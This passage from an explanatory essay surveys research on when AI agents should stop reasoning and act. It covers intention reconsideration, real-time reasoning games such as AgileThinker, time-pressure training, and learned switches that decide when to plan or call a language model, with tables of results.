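Pollack attributes the peak to two opposing effects. In a slow world, the agent has time to consider the few options that come up, so ignoring some of them saves little. As the world speeds up, saving time becomes more valuable, but so does each opportunity, because the agent can complete fewer of its tasks. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly all their tasks.

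In these experiments, the designer fixed the agent's degree of commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001) instead let the agent choose at each moment whether to reconsider. The agent used Russell and Wefald's method to estimate the value of deliberating, and deliberated only if this was higher than the value of the next step in its plan. It did better in Tileworld than agents with fixed policies, but it needed accurate statistics on how the world changed, and these had to stay the same.

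### Three games that do not wait

Reasoning language models face the same problem, since they may write thousands of tokens before they act. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built the Real-Time Reasoning Gym to test them. It contains three games:

- In Freeway, the player crosses several lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it.
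- In Snake, the player eats food that soon disappears, and dies if it runs into an obstacle or its own growing body.
- In Overcooked, the player makes and serves soup with a partner that follows its own script.

The games measure time in tokens. At the lowest time pressure, the game moves on after every 32,000 tokens the agent generates, and at the highest, after every 4,000. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, it keeps moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, or stands still in Overcooked.

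Wen and colleagues compared three designs. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose one action at every step of the game. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, to write a sequence of actions, however many game steps passed in the meantime. Their own design, *AgileThinker*, runs both models in parallel. R1 keeps planning, and near the end of each step V3 reads the latest state of the game and R1's unfinished reasoning, then chooses an action. AgileThinker can therefore act while it plans, like the robot arm that followed old commands while its network computed new ones.

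The table shows average scores across the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best score any agent achieved.

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent failed under time pressure because its plans were out of date. In one game of Snake, it was still reasoning about an earlier position when the snake hit a wall. The reactive agent always answered in time, but with 8,000 tokens per step, its average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. In another game, the reactive agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself three moves later. AgileThinker avoided the trap because R1 had already identified it in its unfinished reasoning.

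AgileThinker's advantage might have come from the extra computation used in running two models at once. Wen and colleagues therefore made the two models take turns, so that together they produced tokens no faster than a single model. At medium difficulty and 8,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker still outscored the reactive agent, by 0.72 to 0.32 in Freeway, 0.58 to 0.49 in Snake and 0.85 to 0.37 in Overcooked.

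AgileThinker wasn't the best design in every condition. In Snake, planning alone scored 0.96 and AgileThinker 0.83 with 32,000 tokens per step. With 4,000, the reactive agent scored 0.48 and AgileThinker 0.42. The reactive agent also did better at 4,000 tokens per step with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on hard games, averaging 0.42 across the three games to AgileThinker's 0.39. Combining the two methods is most useful when an agent has time for some planning but not enough to finish it.

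Wen and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies. The first cut off R1's reasoning at 4,000 tokens, which gave an average score of about 0.01 because the model usually hadn't chosen an action by then. The second had R1 write a short program to choose the actions. In Freeway, where a standard search finds the best route, this scored about 0.95 with at least 16,000 tokens per step, but in Snake it scored no higher than 0.24 at any speed.

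The time pressure was mild by human standards. When the researchers repeated the test in real time, each step lasted six minutes, about as long as DeepSeek's service took to produce 8,000 tokens. AgileThinker still did best in all three games. A model that produced tokens a hundred times faster would have room for far more reasoning in each step, so the scores depend on the model's speed as well as the agent's design.

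### Training an agent under time pressure

AgileThinker combines two models that learned to reason without time pressure. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single model, Qwen3-4B, to decide when to keep reasoning and when to act. They rewarded it for succeeding in versions of Snake and Frogger, a road-crossing game much like Freeway. Each game had three training tasks and a fourth used only for testing.

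The training had three parts:

1. The game kept moving while the model reasoned, so the model could lose by thinking for too long.
2. Each new state of the game appeared in the middle of the model's reasoning, so it could change its mind before acting.
3. The game started slowly, with 1,600 tokens per step, and sped up on a fixed schedule.

To reach a final speed of 50 tokens per step, the schedule cut the time per step by about 19% after every 40 training rounds. Over 640 rounds, these 16 cuts shortened the time by a factor of 32.

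The researchers tested agents at speeds from 400 tokens per step down to 50. From the first speed to the last, the agent trained in this way lost 18% of its reward on familiar kinds of task and 31% on new ones. An agent trained on games that paused until it acted lost at least 97% on both. Another agent, trained under a fixed cap that forced it to act before each step ended, lost 43% on familiar kinds of task and 54% on new ones.

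The reasons for failure differed too. The new task in Frogger was to cross the road and come back. The table shows how the attempts ended.

| Training | Tokens per step | Succeeded | Made a wrong move | Failed to move in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that waited | 400 | 49% | 0% | 51% |
| Games that waited | 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed cap on reasoning | 400 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Fixed cap on reasoning | 50 | 24% | 76% | 0% |
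| All three parts | 400 | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| All three parts | 50 | 69% | 12% | 19% |

One agent had trained on games that waited for it to move, and it reasoned well but too slowly. The capped agent always moved in time, but when the game ran fast it often couldn't finish working out the right move. The agent with the full training made some mistakes of both kinds. Unlike the capped agent, it could spend several steps on a hard decision if nothing was about to hit it.

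In Snake, Schneider and colleagues added the parts of the training one at a time. On familiar tasks at 50 tokens per step, training in a moving game raised the reward from 0.02 to 0.55, adding new observations during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually speeding the game up raised it to 0.85. On the new task at the same speed, the final reward was only 0.60, and the gradual schedule contributed 0.03 of that. The schedule helped more on the new task when the game was slower, raising the reward from 0.56 to 0.73 at 100 tokens per step and from 0.67 to 0.89 at 200.

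#### Why AgileThinker did so much worse here

Schneider and colleagues also tested AgileThinker, using the model trained on games that waited for each move. On the new tasks, AgileThinker averaged 18% of the possible reward across all speeds, compared with 83% for the agent with the full training. Wen and colleagues had found AgileThinker fairly robust to time pressure, but the two studies differ in several ways.

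Schneider and colleagues' games differed from Wen and colleagues' most in speed. They ran 80 times faster, with 50 to 400 tokens per step instead of 4,000 to 32,000. In Wen and colleagues' games, AgileThinker worked best when its reactive model got 2,000 to 5,000 of the 8,000 tokens in a step. Fifty tokens is about 40 words, which leaves almost no room to read an unfinished plan and think about it.

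Wen and colleagues used large general-purpose models with no training on the games, while Schneider and colleagues used a small model trained on them. Their comparison shows that training a small model for a fast game works much better than adding a second process to one trained for slow games, but not that running two processes is a bad idea. AgileThinker might do much better if its reactive half were also trained under time pressure, but neither group tried this.

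Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Wen and colleagues say that their gym is for comparing designs that use the same model, and that comparing scores across models may be unfair. A stronger model might find good moves with far fewer tokens, so it could score much higher, and a different design might work best. But reasoning always takes some time, so a fast enough game would leave any model short of it.

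### Learning when to plan

An agent can also learn to switch between a fast method and a slow one. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) gave an agent a fast policy and a planner, then used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy that chooses between them. The fast policy had learned by imitating the planner on half of the tasks, so it was often wrong on the other half.

The switch needs some sign of when the fast policy is out of its depth. Labiosa and Hanna built the fast policy from four neural networks. For tasks with a fixed set of moves, they averaged the probabilities the networks gave to each move and calculated the uncertainty

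$$u(s)=-\sum_j \bar P(j)\log \bar P(j)$$

where *P̄*(*j*) is the average probability of move *j* in state *s*. With two possible moves, *u* is about 0.06 if the average is 99% to 1%, and 0.69 if it is 50–50. For continuous movement, they measured how far apart the networks' outputs were. The switch also received the distance to the goal, its own previous choice and a short history of all three measurements.

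At each decision, the agent could use the fast policy for one move or make a short, medium or long plan and carry it out to the end. Each move took one unit of time, and planning took half a unit for each move planned. A ten-move plan therefore took 15 units to make and carry out, so the fast policy was better if it could make the same progress in 14 moves or fewer.

The table shows the average time taken, including planning.

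| Task | Learned switch | Always the fast policy | Best fixed plan length | Share of choices that used the fast policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Fetching a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Moving freely to a goal | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

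The switch saved the most time with the boxes and the robot arm, and very little in two of the other tasks. Without the uncertainty score, the average time across all five tasks rose from 24.1 to 36.8, and without the history it rose to 43.5. The history probably helps the agent notice when it has stopped getting closer to the goal.

The switch also responded sensibly to changed conditions. When planning took more time, the agent planned less. When its movements became slightly random, it used the fast policy for about 70% of choices instead of 45%, and made far fewer long plans. In another experiment, Labiosa and Hanna let the fast policy keep learning from the planner's actions. The agent gradually stopped planning because the fast policy became good enough at every task.

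These tasks were easier than acting in a changing world because the planner had a perfect model and nothing moved while it was planning. Delay lowered the agent's score, but it couldn't make a plan out of date or put the agent in danger.

### A robot that learns when to call a language model

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Robot Think?*, trained a similar switch for a household robot that can ask a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for help. At each step the robot can act without help, ask for a plan of up to 256 tokens, or ask for a plan and then a check, each up to 512 tokens. The switch's inputs are the instruction, recent actions and whether they succeeded, and the remaining computing budget.

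They trained the switch on abstract tasks with a simple rule for how much thinking helps. If an action would normally fail with probability *P*, then after thinking it fails with probability

$$P_{\text{think}}=(1-\eta u)\,P$$

where *u* is the robot's uncertainty and *η* is how effective reasoning is. Suppose an action fails 40% of the time and *η* is 0.8. Thinking reduces the failure rate to 24% if *u* is 0.5, but only to 37% if *u* is 0.1. The reward subtracts a penalty for delay, so the switch learns to ask for help mainly when the robot is uncertain.

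Liu and colleagues then tested the switch in a simulated house with real calls to the language model. The table compares the switch with calling the model at every step and with a hand-written rule that called the model when uncertainty passed a threshold.

| Task | Method | Success | Time per attempt | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Always call the model | 84.0% | 42.3 s | 4,100 |
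| Navigation | Hand-written rule | 72.4% | 27.6 s | 1,700 |
| Navigation | Learned switch | 82.7% | 25.1 s | 980 |
| Delivery | Always call the model | 71.2% | 55.1 s | 4,500 |
| Delivery | Hand-written rule | 60.5% | 36.9 s | 2,100 |
| Delivery | Learned switch | 69.5% | 33.7 s | 1,350 |

The learned switch took about 40% less time than constant reasoning and succeeded nearly as often. With only 50 attempts at each kind of task, the differences in success could partly be luck, but the savings in time and tokens are much clearer.

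The learned switch also adapted when Liu and colleagues suddenly cut the remaining computing budget in one of the abstract tests. The robot using it reduced its calls to the model from 11.3 to 7.6 per attempt, and its success rate fell from 88% to 75%. The robot using the hand-written rule called the model slightly more often than before, and its success rate fell from 79% to 62%.

As in Labiosa and Hanna's tasks, delay affected the robot only through its score. No physical robot has yet used the switch, and in simulation no one collided with the robot while it waited for an answer. Schneider and colleagues' agent is better evidence about acting under time pressure because its games penalized delay directly, although they were much simpler than a house.

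### Does learning when to think escape the regress?

Learned switches avoid the regress of thinking about how long to think, at least at the moment of choice, because the last step takes very little computation, as Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez recommended. Liu and colleagues' switch is a small network with three hidden layers that runs in a tiny fraction of the 0.8 seconds an average call to the language model takes. It has learned from experience when thinking is worthwhile, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's agent calculated the value of thinking.

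That experience takes a lot of computation. Schneider and colleagues' model played at least 160,000 games in a training run, and each run ended at one particular speed. As with the chess network that learned from Stockfish, training saves time overall only if the system is used enough. In navigation, Liu and colleagues' switch saves about 17 seconds per attempt compared with constant reasoning. If training took a whole day of computing, the robot would need about 5,000 attempts to recover that time. But a day of computing beforehand may matter much less than 17 seconds in the middle of a task, so moving the work into training can be worthwhile even before the robot has recovered the time.

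The people who train the switch also have to decide how hard to look for a good one. Labiosa and Hanna used the standard settings of their training software and left the effect of other plan lengths for later work. They stopped once they had a switch that beat the fixed strategies, and didn't try to prove it was the best possible. So the regress ends when somebody accepts a good enough result. Nobody calculated whether stopping there was the best use of the researchers' time, as an optimiser could claim.

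A learned switch also depends on the world staying similar to the one it trained in. Liu and colleagues found some tolerance for change, as success fell by less than 2.5 percentage points when the language model answered 50% more slowly. A bigger risk is that the fast policy will be wrong but confident. Labiosa and Hanna's four networks learned from the same examples, so they may all make the same mistake, and the uncertainty score would then fail to trigger planning.

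An agent could keep adjusting its switch after training, much as Bratman and colleagues suggested for the override. It would then have to learn from real delays and collisions. Schneider and colleagues could start with a slow game and speed it up as their model improved, but they point out that nobody can slow down the physical world while a robot practises.
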